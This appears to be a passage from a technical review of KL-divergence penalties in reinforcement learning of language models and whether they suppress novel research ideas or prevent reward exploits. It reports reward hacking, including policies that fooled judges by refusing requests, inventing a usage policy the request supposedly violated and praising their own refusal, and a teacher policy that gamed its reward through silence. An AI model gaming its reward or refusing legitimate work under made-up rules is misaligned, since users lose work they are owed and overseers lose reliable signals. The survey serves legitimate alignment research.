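No published experiment seems to have trained a model to propose research ideas at several values of β and measured how novel the ideas are. Tong and colleagues report one value for their generator, Si and colleagues don't report any, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues never vary theirs on the same problem. Existing sweeps of β cover summaries, proofs and problems with known solutions.

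Such an experiment would be feasible with existing tools. The idea generator with the citation judge would be a convenient starting point because its paper already describes the data, reward and other settings. Repeating the training with β at 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 would show whether the generator's ideas become less probable under the original model as the penalty weakens. The guessing game could estimate those probabilities without counting changes in wording. Experts who didn't know which run an idea came from could rate its novelty and promise separately, and a team could carry out a sample of the ideas.

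Each setting would need several runs, since runs with the same β can end at quite different divergences. The experiment would also need a second judge that isn't biased toward familiar work. With the citation judge alone, a weaker penalty might just produce more fashionable ideas, and the experiment would mainly measure the judge's bias.

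## Can the penalty tell a bold idea from an exploit of the reward?

The penalty can't tell a bold idea from an exploit, because it depends only on probabilities. An improbable output with a high score may be a discovery, or it may be an exploit that scores well only because of an error in the reward, and the penalty treats the two alike. A defender of the penalty could still argue that exploits outnumber discoveries among such outputs, so holding all of them back does more good than harm. Whether that is true depends on how often the reward is wrong and on which outputs it gets wrong.

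*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, uses the odds formula for the optimal policy to show that exploitation arises only where the reward ranks a worse output above a better one. Where the reward ranks outputs correctly, there is no exploitation for the penalty to prevent.

If an exploit and a new solution both pass a pass-or-fail reward, and the reference model produces the exploit 100 times as often, the optimal policy does too. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) therefore concludes that the penalty helps only if the reference model's mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would reach without it. In one of its experiments, raising β to 0.3 cancelled a reduction in exploits that training otherwise achieved, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

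### How true quality rises and then falls

The standard evidence for the penalty comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings were too expensive to collect throughout training, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of replies. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

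They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With either method, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d ( g − h d )

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d ( g − h log d )

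The constant g sets the early gain, and h sets how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. The gain peaks at d = g/(2h) for best-of-n and at d = exp(g/h − 1) for reinforcement learning. It falls back to zero at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and 7.4 times for reinforcement learning, if the curves hold that far.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller h, while g hardly changed under reinforcement learning. Lowering h from a third of g to a quarter, for example, would move the peak from 55 nats to 403. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. How far a policy can safely move therefore seems to depend mainly on the reward model.

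Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and his co-authors added one, the proxy score at a given divergence rose, but the gold score did not measurably change. Training settled at a smaller divergence, an effect they compare to early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how far a policy moves without steering it toward better outputs.

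Random noise in the scores can't easily explain the fall. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, expected quality always rises with the proxy score, though by less than the score does. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after the extra length stops improving the answers.

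Novel research ideas have the same problem, because a reward model was trained on few examples like them. This is the best argument for the penalty. The experiment doesn't show how large the problem is for research, since it used general instructions as prompts and another model's score as the "true" quality.

### What later experiments found

The same curve appears in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods accurately.

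Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, and the training judges were smaller models that learned from its scores. When the training judges gave a score without reasoning first, training scores rose and gold scores fell, as in the familiar pattern. The gold judge also gave high scores to policies trained with judges that reasoned first.

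But those policies had learned to fool both judges by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and adding an assessment that praised the refusal. One policy, trained from an 8-billion-parameter model, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash this way, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. KL penalties with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 did not solve the problem. Chat models refuse requests fairly often, so this exploit may never have been improbable enough under the reference model for the penalty to matter.

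Improbability may also be the wrong sign to look for when detecting exploits. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that exploits tend to occupy sharp peaks of the reward, where a slight change in the output would lose the high score. Penalising steep gradients worked better than a KL penalty in their tests on human preferences and mathematics. Their theory assumes that similar outputs have similar true quality, but this can fail in research, where one changed line can ruin a proof.

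### Large rewards at almost no divergence

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are extreme enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true value plus an error. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows.

Suppose a reference model's chance of getting a reward above t is 1/t³. A policy can copy this model but raise the total probability of replies with rewards above 1,000 to 1%. Its average reward then rises by about 10 or more, while its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.15 nats. With a threshold of 1 million and a probability of 1 in 100,000, the gain is at least as large and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. With a high enough threshold and a suitable probability, the gain can be arbitrarily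 large and the divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

The true value hardly changes, because the policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time and the huge rewards come from errors. The researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Catastrophic Goodhart requires heavy tails. If the chance of a reward above t were e^−t, the same strategy would produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however high the threshold.

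Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty toward zero raises the true value without limit. Under those conditions, a strong penalty would only limit the gain. But Gao and colleagues saw the true value fall, which suggests that real errors aren't independent of it.

Two open reward models appeared to be light-tailed. A search for high-scoring text found one sequence that was very improbable under the reference model. Using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so larger errors could exist elsewhere.

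A reward with an upper limit prevents the catastrophic case. If the reward runs from 0 to 1, a policy can't raise its average by 0.5 without changing at least half of its output. The idea generator trained on predicted citations had such a limit because its reward was the share of comparisons an idea won. Raw citation counts would be riskier because a few papers receive enormous numbers of citations.

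If a few research ideas are worth thousands of times as much as a typical good one, a capped reward also barely favors them. Without the cap, the reward for a breakthrough could easily offset the penalty, but so could an equally large error in the reward.

### Why simple exploits can be cheap

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, find that the reference model is another weakness. A developer might want to keep the policy close to how trustworthy people behave, but the reference model only imitates those people, so a policy can stay close to it and still do things they would never do.

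Their theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and halves a hypothesis's prior weight for each extra bit in its program. One hypothesis is that people will go on acting as before. Another is that they will do so until some event that has never happened, and then act entirely differently. Both fit the past equally well, so the second is less probable only because its program is longer.

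If the switch takes 30 extra bits to describe, the imitator still gives it a probability of about one in a billion. A policy that makes the switch has a divergence of at most 21 nats, including everything it does afterwards. More training data hardly helps, because the simplest event that has never happened becomes only slightly harder to describe.

Cohen and his co-authors tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher in a conversation, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Its total divergence from the original model was limited to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. With the 20-nat limit, the policy learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too, and each empty reply received a neutral score. The first few silences accounted for much of the permitted divergence. After them, more silence was likely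 under the original model too, so continuing to say nothing added little divergence.

With 10 nats, the policy adopted the same behaviour less consistently. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching to this policy's in about 85% of comparisons, and to the 20-nat policy's in 89%. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who behaves like this. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence scored well for reasons specific to this reward.

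This result is compatible with the complaint that the penalty blocks novelty, because the penalty depends on how improbable a behaviour is, and unprecedented behaviour need not be very improbable. Silence is easy to describe, but a research idea with a specific mechanism requires many particular choices. The core idea of a typical recent paper had a surprisal of up to 48.5 nats under Fable 5.1. A limit of 20 nats would allow a policy of constant silence but not one that always proposed that idea. This comparison is rough because the models differ and 48.5 nats is an upper estimate.

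The penalty should therefore block novelty when an idea is detailed and the prompt gives few hints, but not when the new behaviour is simple. Some good research ideas are simple too, such as dropping an assumption that everyone else makes. In a long project, a policy could also incur the penalty for one strange premise and then work out its consequences in ordinary steps, just as the silent teacher needed only a few heavily penalised replies.

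Cohen and colleagues propose a stricter imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. Where the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. In theory this would close the gap, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. It would also exclude many unprecedented research ideas unless someone approved them, so it would still need a person who can recognise a good one.

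### How well can anyone check a new idea?

Language models are poor judges of novelty, at least by experts' standards. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reconstructed 1,434 research questions from 746 computer-science papers. Models read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five of their own. For 50 cases, two experts and two language models compared the original paper's question with the best of GPT-5.5's five and judged which was less obvious. The experts didn't know which question came from the model.

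| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, but each expert agreed with each language model in only 22% to 40%. The experts found that many of GPT-5.5's questions sounded like research gaps but were narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. The language models often missed this unless the researchers asked about it directly. The sample is small and the experts often disagreed with each other, but the experts and the models clearly leaned in opposite directions.

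Language models have a related weakness as reviewers. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that they focus on technical validity and give novelty less attention than expert reviewers do.

These errors weaken the defence of the penalty. Narrow questions that GPT-5.5 writes without special training are presumably quite probable under a similar reference model. A policy could learn to produce more of them while staying close to that reference model, so a KL penalty would do little to stop it.

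Human experts also struggle to judge untested ideas. In a 2024 study, reviewers rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. The model's ideas came from a procedure that generated 4,000 initial ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, as summarised in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out a random selection of these ideas, 24 from the model and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

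| Measure | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

After execution, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The human ideas then had higher average scores, but with only 43 projects these differences weren't statistically significant. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the model's ideas that were rated more exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting afterward.

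The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Reviewers often assumed that a method would work before it was executed, but afterwards they could see its results and the weaknesses of its experiments. In six projects, the researchers used an automatic evaluation instead of the human evaluation the model had proposed, but excluding those projects didn't change the conclusions.

Selection may also have contributed, because choosing the top ideas from thousands favours those that a judge overrates, as best-of-n sampling does. Keeping only the best of 4,000 samples creates a KL divergence of just 7.3 nats, so ratings can become misleading before a policy has moved far. The study covers only ideas for prompting language models, and its AI-generated ideas came from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may produce ideas that hold up better.

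### How the case for the penalty depends on the check

A better check justifies a weaker penalty, but the improvement may be slow if it comes only from collecting more ratings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on how much true quality a policy can gain from M pairwise comparisons at a KL divergence of K:

gain ≤ s √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

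Here, s is the standard deviation of quality across replies, and p is the fraction of all replies relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model can't raise this limit. If p is 1, the useful divergence is about 7.1 nats with 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats with 300,000. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best achievable gain rose about as slowly as the theory predicts.

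A policy that gives half of its probability to a 69.9-bit idea has a divergence of 23.5 nats. For the limit to keep rising up to that point, M would have to be about 8 billion. Real reward models should need a smaller M, because they can learn from similar replies, whereas the proof treats the quality of every reply as independent. The calculation still suggests that ordinary preference data can't support much confidence in a single, very improbable idea.

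How often a check approves bad proposals matters even more. The judge in the earlier example approved 90% of good proposals and 1% of bad ones, and only one in 10,000 strange-looking proposals was good. The table shows how much a stricter check would help.

| Share of bad proposals approved | Share of approved proposals that are good |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% |

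In the first row, nearly every approved proposal is a mistake, so training without a penalty would mostly reinforce mistakes. In the last row, a penalty would mostly hold back good work. These rates have to apply to the outputs that training finds, because a check that rarely fails on ordinary proposals may fail often on proposals that a policy has learned to write to pass it.

A sound proof checker belongs near the bottom of the table. It already rejects false proofs, so guarding against them is little reason to add a penalty. Rewards from running experiments belong near the middle, because a measured improvement is real evidence but a policy can still exploit a flaw in the measurement. Learned judges of proposals are probably nearer the top, where the case for caution is strongest.

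*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that when the reward is faulty, a divergence penalty gives near-optimal results only if the reference policy or the reward is already good enough, and that weakening the penalty lets the policy exploit the reward's faults. For research proposals, a strong penalty could keep out strange exploits, but it would still let through conventional ideas that judges overrate. Correcting the judges' errors requires better judges or results from doing the research.

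## Which changes let good but improbable ideas through?

Developers can help a good but improbable idea by reducing the extra reward it needs, or by making the policy more likely to sample it. They can change the reward, the reference model or the form of the penalty, or search the model's outputs without changing its weights. Most tests of these changes used mathematics, code or toy problems, not open-ended research proposals. Several of the changes also let exploits through more easily.

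### Cancelling the reference model's preference

MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), the correction that GX-Chen and colleagues designed, changes the reward. The developer first chooses a threshold for a good reply. Among the sampled replies that reach it, training picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. Every reply y that reaches the threshold then gets the reward

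r_new(y) = r(z) + β log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

Replies below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. The new term cancels π_ref(y) in the formula for the optimal policy, so all good replies become equally likely.

Suppose a familiar idea has a reference probability of 1 in 100 and a reward of 0.80, and an unusual one has a probability of 1 in 100 million and a reward of 0.95. At β = 0.05, the ordinary optimal policy produces the familiar idea about 50,000 times as often. With a threshold of 0.75, MARA leaves the familiar idea's reward at 0.80 and raises the unusual one's to 1.49, which makes the two ideas equally likely. The unusual idea would also get 1.49 if its original score were 0.76, so MARA discards the judge's ranking of ideas above the threshold. This does little harm if the differences in score are mostly noise, but a lot if one idea is far better than the rest.

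In the toy task of picking 1 or 2, ordinary training nearly always collapsed onto one answer, but many MARA runs gave both answers about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on chat prompts and scored its answers to creative questions with a reward model they hadn't used in training. The average score was 1.32 with GRPO, 1.45 with MARA and the usual KL penalty, and 1.60 with MARA and a forward KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.1, so only MARA with forward KL was clearly better than GRPO. The number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.96 with GRPO, 4.14 with MARA and the usual penalty, and 4.62 with MARA and forward KL.

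The chemistry test is closer to research. A model proposed molecules, and the reward combined predicted binding strength with ease of synthesis. Adding MARA to an established training method, REINVENT, increased the number of unique high-scoring molecules by 4% to 12%, depending on the task and threshold. The molecules' broader structural variety barely changed, so the gain may have come mostly from variants of similar structures.

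MARA can only raise the reward of replies that the policy samples. It also equalises the probabilities of exact texts, so an idea with many acceptable wordings gets a larger share than one with few, and part of the bonus rewards odd phrasing. Correcting for this would require an estimate of each idea's total probability.

Exploits that pass the threshold also get bonuses, and the least probable ones get the largest. In the example, an exploit with a probability of 1 in a trillion would gain 1.15, compared with 0.69 for the unusual idea. The penalty still holds back replies below the threshold, but above it only the judge protects against exploits. If good strange proposals are rare, MARA could spread the policy mostly over bad proposals, even with a judge that seldom approves bad ones.

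### Paying for novelty

A bonus can also reward replies for differing from what the model has already produced. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compare it with the embeddings of the model's other answers to the same prompt. The bonus is

bonus(y) = 1 − (highest cosine similarity to another answer), if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

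Training adds a multiple of this bonus to the normalised GRPO advantage. Because of the correctness condition, novel but incorrect responses get no bonus.

The bonus doesn't depend on the reference model. A conventional solution earns it if the policy hasn't given that solution before, and a very improbable one stops earning it once the policy repeats it. The bonus therefore mainly counteracts the feedback loop that makes common answers more common.

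On six sets of mathematics problems, the novelty bonus raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 by 4.0 percentage points and its pass@16 by 4.2, compared with GRPO. The full method also restarts hard problems from partial solutions that the model wrote with little uncertainty. It raised pass@1 from 47.1% to 52.0% and pass@16 from 66.4% to 73.2%. The restarts alone lowered pass@16 by 1.2 points, perhaps because a model is most certain when its reasoning is familiar. On a second model, the full method gained only 1.0 point on pass@1 and 2.6 on pass@16.

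For research proposals, a learned judge would have to replace the answer check, and an exploit that fooled the judge could receive another bonus each time its form changed. Two proposals with the same underlying idea may also have different embeddings because their wording or topic differs.

Two other methods add exploration bonuses to TTT-Discover, which trains a model on a single problem. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu et al., 2026) trains a small network to predict how the policy's internal state will change after each token. The bonus grows with the network's prediction error on tokens that were not the policy's most probable choice. CURIO keeps a correction toward the original model, with a coefficient of 0.1.

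CURIO beat TTT-Discover on five of six mathematical problems and tied on the sixth, on average over three runs with each of three model sizes. Most margins were small. On Erdős' minimum overlap problem, the largest model's bound improved from 0.380918 to 0.380880. The biggest gain was on a Hadamard matrix problem, where the score rose from 0.785 to 0.928. The strongest bonus the team tried did worse than no bonus on some tasks. Feng and colleagues caution that a step with a high prediction error isn't necessarily novel, because the error also depends on the predictor's capacity.

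In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) train five adapters, which are small sets of adjustable weights added to one frozen model. They use a bonus equal to the entropy of the adapters' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. The bonus is zero when all five are unsure in the same way and large when each is fairly confident of something different. Such disagreement may mark a region the model hasn't learned yet.

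This bonus improved the best result on three of four mathematical problems, and at the end of training the policy still used several kinds of solution, while the baseline had nearly settled on one. For packing 26 circles into a square, it reached the published TTT-Discover result in 384 attempts. Without a separate term to keep the adapters different, their disagreement almost vanished within two passes. Each comparison used a single run, so luck could explain some of the differences.

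Both methods still pull the trained model toward the original. Both also rely on programs that can score a solution exactly, so neither test shows what a curiosity bonus would do with a judge that sometimes rates an idea highly only because it is strange.

### Moving the reference model

Developers can also reset the reference model to a recent copy of the policy, as ProRL did. The optimal-policy formula shows what repeated resets do. If each round of training reaches its optimum, every round multiplies a reply's probability by another factor of exp(r/β). After K rounds,

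π_K(y) = π_ref(y) exp(K r(y)/β) / Z

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that this is the optimal policy for a single round with a penalty of β/K. At β = 0.05, an idea a million times less probable than its rival needs a score lead of 0.69 to become equally probable after one round, and 0.069 after ten. If the two ideas score the same, no number of resets changes their relative odds.

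The total divergence can become much larger than the sum of the divergences in each round. Suppose the reference model is right once in a billion replies, the reward is 1 for a correct reply and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.1.

| Round | Chance of a correct reply | Divergence from that round's reference model, nats | Divergence from the original model, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 45,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
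| 2 | 33% | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 1.1 | 20.7 |

The three rounds add up to 4.0 nats, yet the final policy is 20.7 nats from where it started. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) similarly distinguishes a fixed reference model, which keeps the policy within a limited region around it, from resets, which limit each round's movement but not the total. The table assumes that training finds the correct reply in the first round, which would take about a billion samples.

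*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to prefer resets to a lower β. In its example problem, the original model gives the best reply at least one time in six. Ordinary policy-gradient training still drives that reply's probability extremely low before it recovers, even though the average reward rises throughout. A fixed penalty doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy counteracts the drop only after the probability is already very low.

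With resets, each round can use a strong penalty and still contribute to a large total change. Huang and colleagues prove that, for most prompts, every policy during training then gives the best reply at least half as often as the original model did. The proof assumes that training solves each round accurately, and their full guarantees cover only a simplified kind of model. The number of samples required also grows in proportion to the best reply's rarity, so even with resets, finding an idea with a probability of 5 in 10^15 would take an enormous number of samples.

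*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA training run that used resets in this way on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The team reset the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped improving. They reported gains of 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles, though some of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format. The run took about 16,000 GPU-hours.

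It is unclear how much the resets contributed. When the team extended the first stage without a reset, scores on a coding test dropped sharply, whereas training continued to improve after a reset. But each reset also restarted the optimizer, the part of the software that tracks past updates, and later stages changed the data, the reward and the number of samples. The penalty was also so small (β = 0.0001) that even a 69.9-bit idea would have needed a lead of only 0.005 under the original reference model. The resets therefore probably helped the training process more than they changed which ideas the objective favoured.

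Ackermann and colleagues tested resets in a setting where over-optimization was a danger. They trained models to summarise posts using a learned reward, then judged the summaries with a separate gold reward model. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate against human-written summaries rose from 62.2% with a fixed reference model to 78.1% with resets, which no fixed β matched. Resets also raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points for two of the other three models and left the third about the same. On general instructions, resets helped one model slightly but did worse than a fixed penalty for two others. Resets also required many more training steps.

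The summarisation result shows that resets needn't increase exploitation. But the formula doesn't distinguish a correct reply from a wrong one that a faulty checker accepts, so the table would be the same if the billion-to-one reply were an exploit. Once the policy has learned an exploit, a reset builds it into the reference model, and the penalty then makes it harder for the policy to unlearn. A developer would need to check the policy with an independent judge before each reset.

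### Changing where and how the penalty applies

A developer can apply the penalty to some replies and not others. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried penalising only wrong answers in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, so that correct ones could become more probable without penalty. Across five mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter model's average single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) was 44.5% with the ordinary penalty, 46.8% with the penalty on errors only and 48.7% with no penalty. The narrower penalty recovered about half of the lost accuracy, but it didn't increase the share of problems the model could solve when given many attempts.

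The penalty could also be weaker at particular tokens. A text's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, and a few tokens may determine the idea while the rest are routine. If those few accounted for all of an idea's 13.8-nat disadvantage, cutting β from 0.05 to 0.005 there would reduce the reward lead it needs from 0.69 to 0.069. Finding the right tokens is difficult. Riaz and colleagues face a similar problem with their bonus, and average it over the 7% of tokens where their adapters disagree most. An exploit may also depend on only a few tokens, and a weaker penalty there would reduce the lead it needs in the same way.

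Anchored Policy Optimization, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, replaces the KL penalty with a rule about which tokens the reference model considers plausible. At each position, the plausible set is the reference model's eight most probable tokens. When an answer is wrong, training lowers this quantity for each of its tokens y:

1.05 × π(y)/π_old(y) − 0.1 × S(π)/S(π_ref)

Here π_old is the snapshot that generated the answer, and S is the total probability a model gives to the plausible set, excluding y. The first term makes the wrong token less likely, and the second makes the plausible alternatives more likely. Correct answers have no such term.

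Compared with no penalty, this method raised average pass@1 on the same 7-billion-parameter model from 48.7% to 50.7%, and the share of problems solved within many attempts from 76.6% to 78.1%. The original model's share was 76.9%. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the method raised this share from 43.8% to 47.1%, still below the original model's 55.1%.

Tokens with probabilities of 1% and 60% count as equally plausible if both are in the top eight. An idea made up of many mildly unusual choices could therefore survive, even if the combination is extremely improbable. This doesn't help an idea that depends on a token outside the top eight. When Wang and colleagues fed a model the reference solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems, 2.5% of the tokens fell outside its top eight. At that rate, a 200-token solution would contain about five. Some of them must be matters of wording, but a truly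 new concept seems likely to depend on tokens the model ranks low.

This rule acts only on answers marked wrong, so it gives almost no protection against exploits that pass the check. It is better suited to mathematics problems graded by a reliable checker than to proposals graded by a learned judge.

Another option is to change the divergence. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) uses forward KL, with a reference model reweighted by reward, to reach high-reward answers that are improbable under the original model. Forward KL sharply reduces the reward advantage that a rare idea needs, though comparisons on mathematics have been mixed. It also does little to prevent strange outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimal policy can give probability to replies that the reference model would never produce, if they earn the highest reward.

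### Sampling many ideas and keeping the best

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and use best-of-N sampling. This method has no penalty term, but N limits how far the result can diverge from the reference model.

To find the limit, suppose no two replies have the same score, and let u be the fraction of the reference model's replies that score below a given reply. For one random reply, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N u^(N−1), so that is how many times more probable selection has made the reply. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, log N + (N − 1) E[log u]. For the best of N, the average of log u is −1/N, which gives

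KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

If some replies tie, the divergence can be lower but not higher. The table compares this limit with the chance of finding a rare idea.

| Replies sampled | Limit on KL divergence, nats | Chance that a 1-in-1-million idea appears | Chance that a 1-in-10-billion idea appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.1% | 1 in 10 million |
| 25,600 | 9.2 | 2.5% | 1 in 390,000 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 63% | 1 in 10,000 |
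| 1 billion | 19.7 | almost certain | 10% |

Each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples, so even a billion samples provide less than the 23.5 nats needed for a 69.9-bit idea to appear in half of the replies.

Best-of-N selection avoids dropping an idea during training because it leaves the reference model unchanged. In the problem Huang and colleagues constructed, a handful of samples is enough to find the best reply, while ordinary training takes an enormous number of steps. Once a rare idea is sampled, best-of-N picks it if it scores even slightly higher than the others. If it only ties with familiar ideas, choosing randomly among the tied samples preserves their relative odds under the reference model.

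Unlike most of these methods, sampling and selection has been tested on research ideas. In the study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, ratings of the AI-generated ideas fell after the ideas were carried out. The limit on divergence keeps out exploits too rare to appear in the sample, but selection favours any exploit that does appear. The method also needs a score for every candidate, which is practical for short programs but not for a million laboratory experiments.

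### Feeding results back into the prompt

Unlike best-of-N, evolutionary search uses good early results to guide later samples. The program stores the best solutions, puts some into new prompts, and asks the model to improve them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known example.

The idea in the earlier example is made up of five choices, each with a 1-in-725 chance of being sampled. Sampling all five at once would take about 200 trillion attempts on average, while a search that saves each correct choice before looking for the next would take about 3,600. As with training, the search works only if partial progress improves the score.

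Feng and colleagues compared several kinds of search with trained models, using the same 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows averages over three runs, and higher is better in every column.

| Method | Does training change the weights? | Removing noise from blood-cell data | Second autocorrelation inequality | Hadamard matrix problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 25,600 | no | 0.627 | 0.932 | 0.555 |
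| AlphaEvolve, open-source version | no | 0.674 | 0.895 | 0.559 |
| ShinkaEvolve | no | 0.679 | 0.850 | 0.566 |
| SimpleTES | no | 0.696 | 0.946 | 0.578 |
| TTT-Discover | yes | 0.684 | 0.946 | 0.581 |
| CURIO | yes | 0.701 | 0.948 | 0.605 |

SimpleTES, which refines many separate lines of solutions, did better than best-of-N on all three tasks with the same nominal number of samples, although the two methods may have used different amounts of compute. But feedback doesn't always help. On the autocorrelation problem, plain sampling beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. SimpleTES also matched or nearly matched TTT-Discover on the mathematics and beat it on the cell data, so a frozen model with a good search procedure can compete with one that learns during the search.

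Evolutionary search also beat the baselines in the machine-learning experiments by Si, Yang and colleagues. A program measured every result in those experiments, as in the mathematics and the cell data. A search over written proposals would have to rely on a judge's opinion at each step, and would build later proposals on the ones the judge had overrated.

If a program exploits a flaw in the scoring, the search may select it and copy it into later prompts, just as it would a good idea. But the exploit exists only in the stored solutions, not in the model's weights, so a developer who notices it can delete those solutions, fix the scoring and resume the search with the same model.
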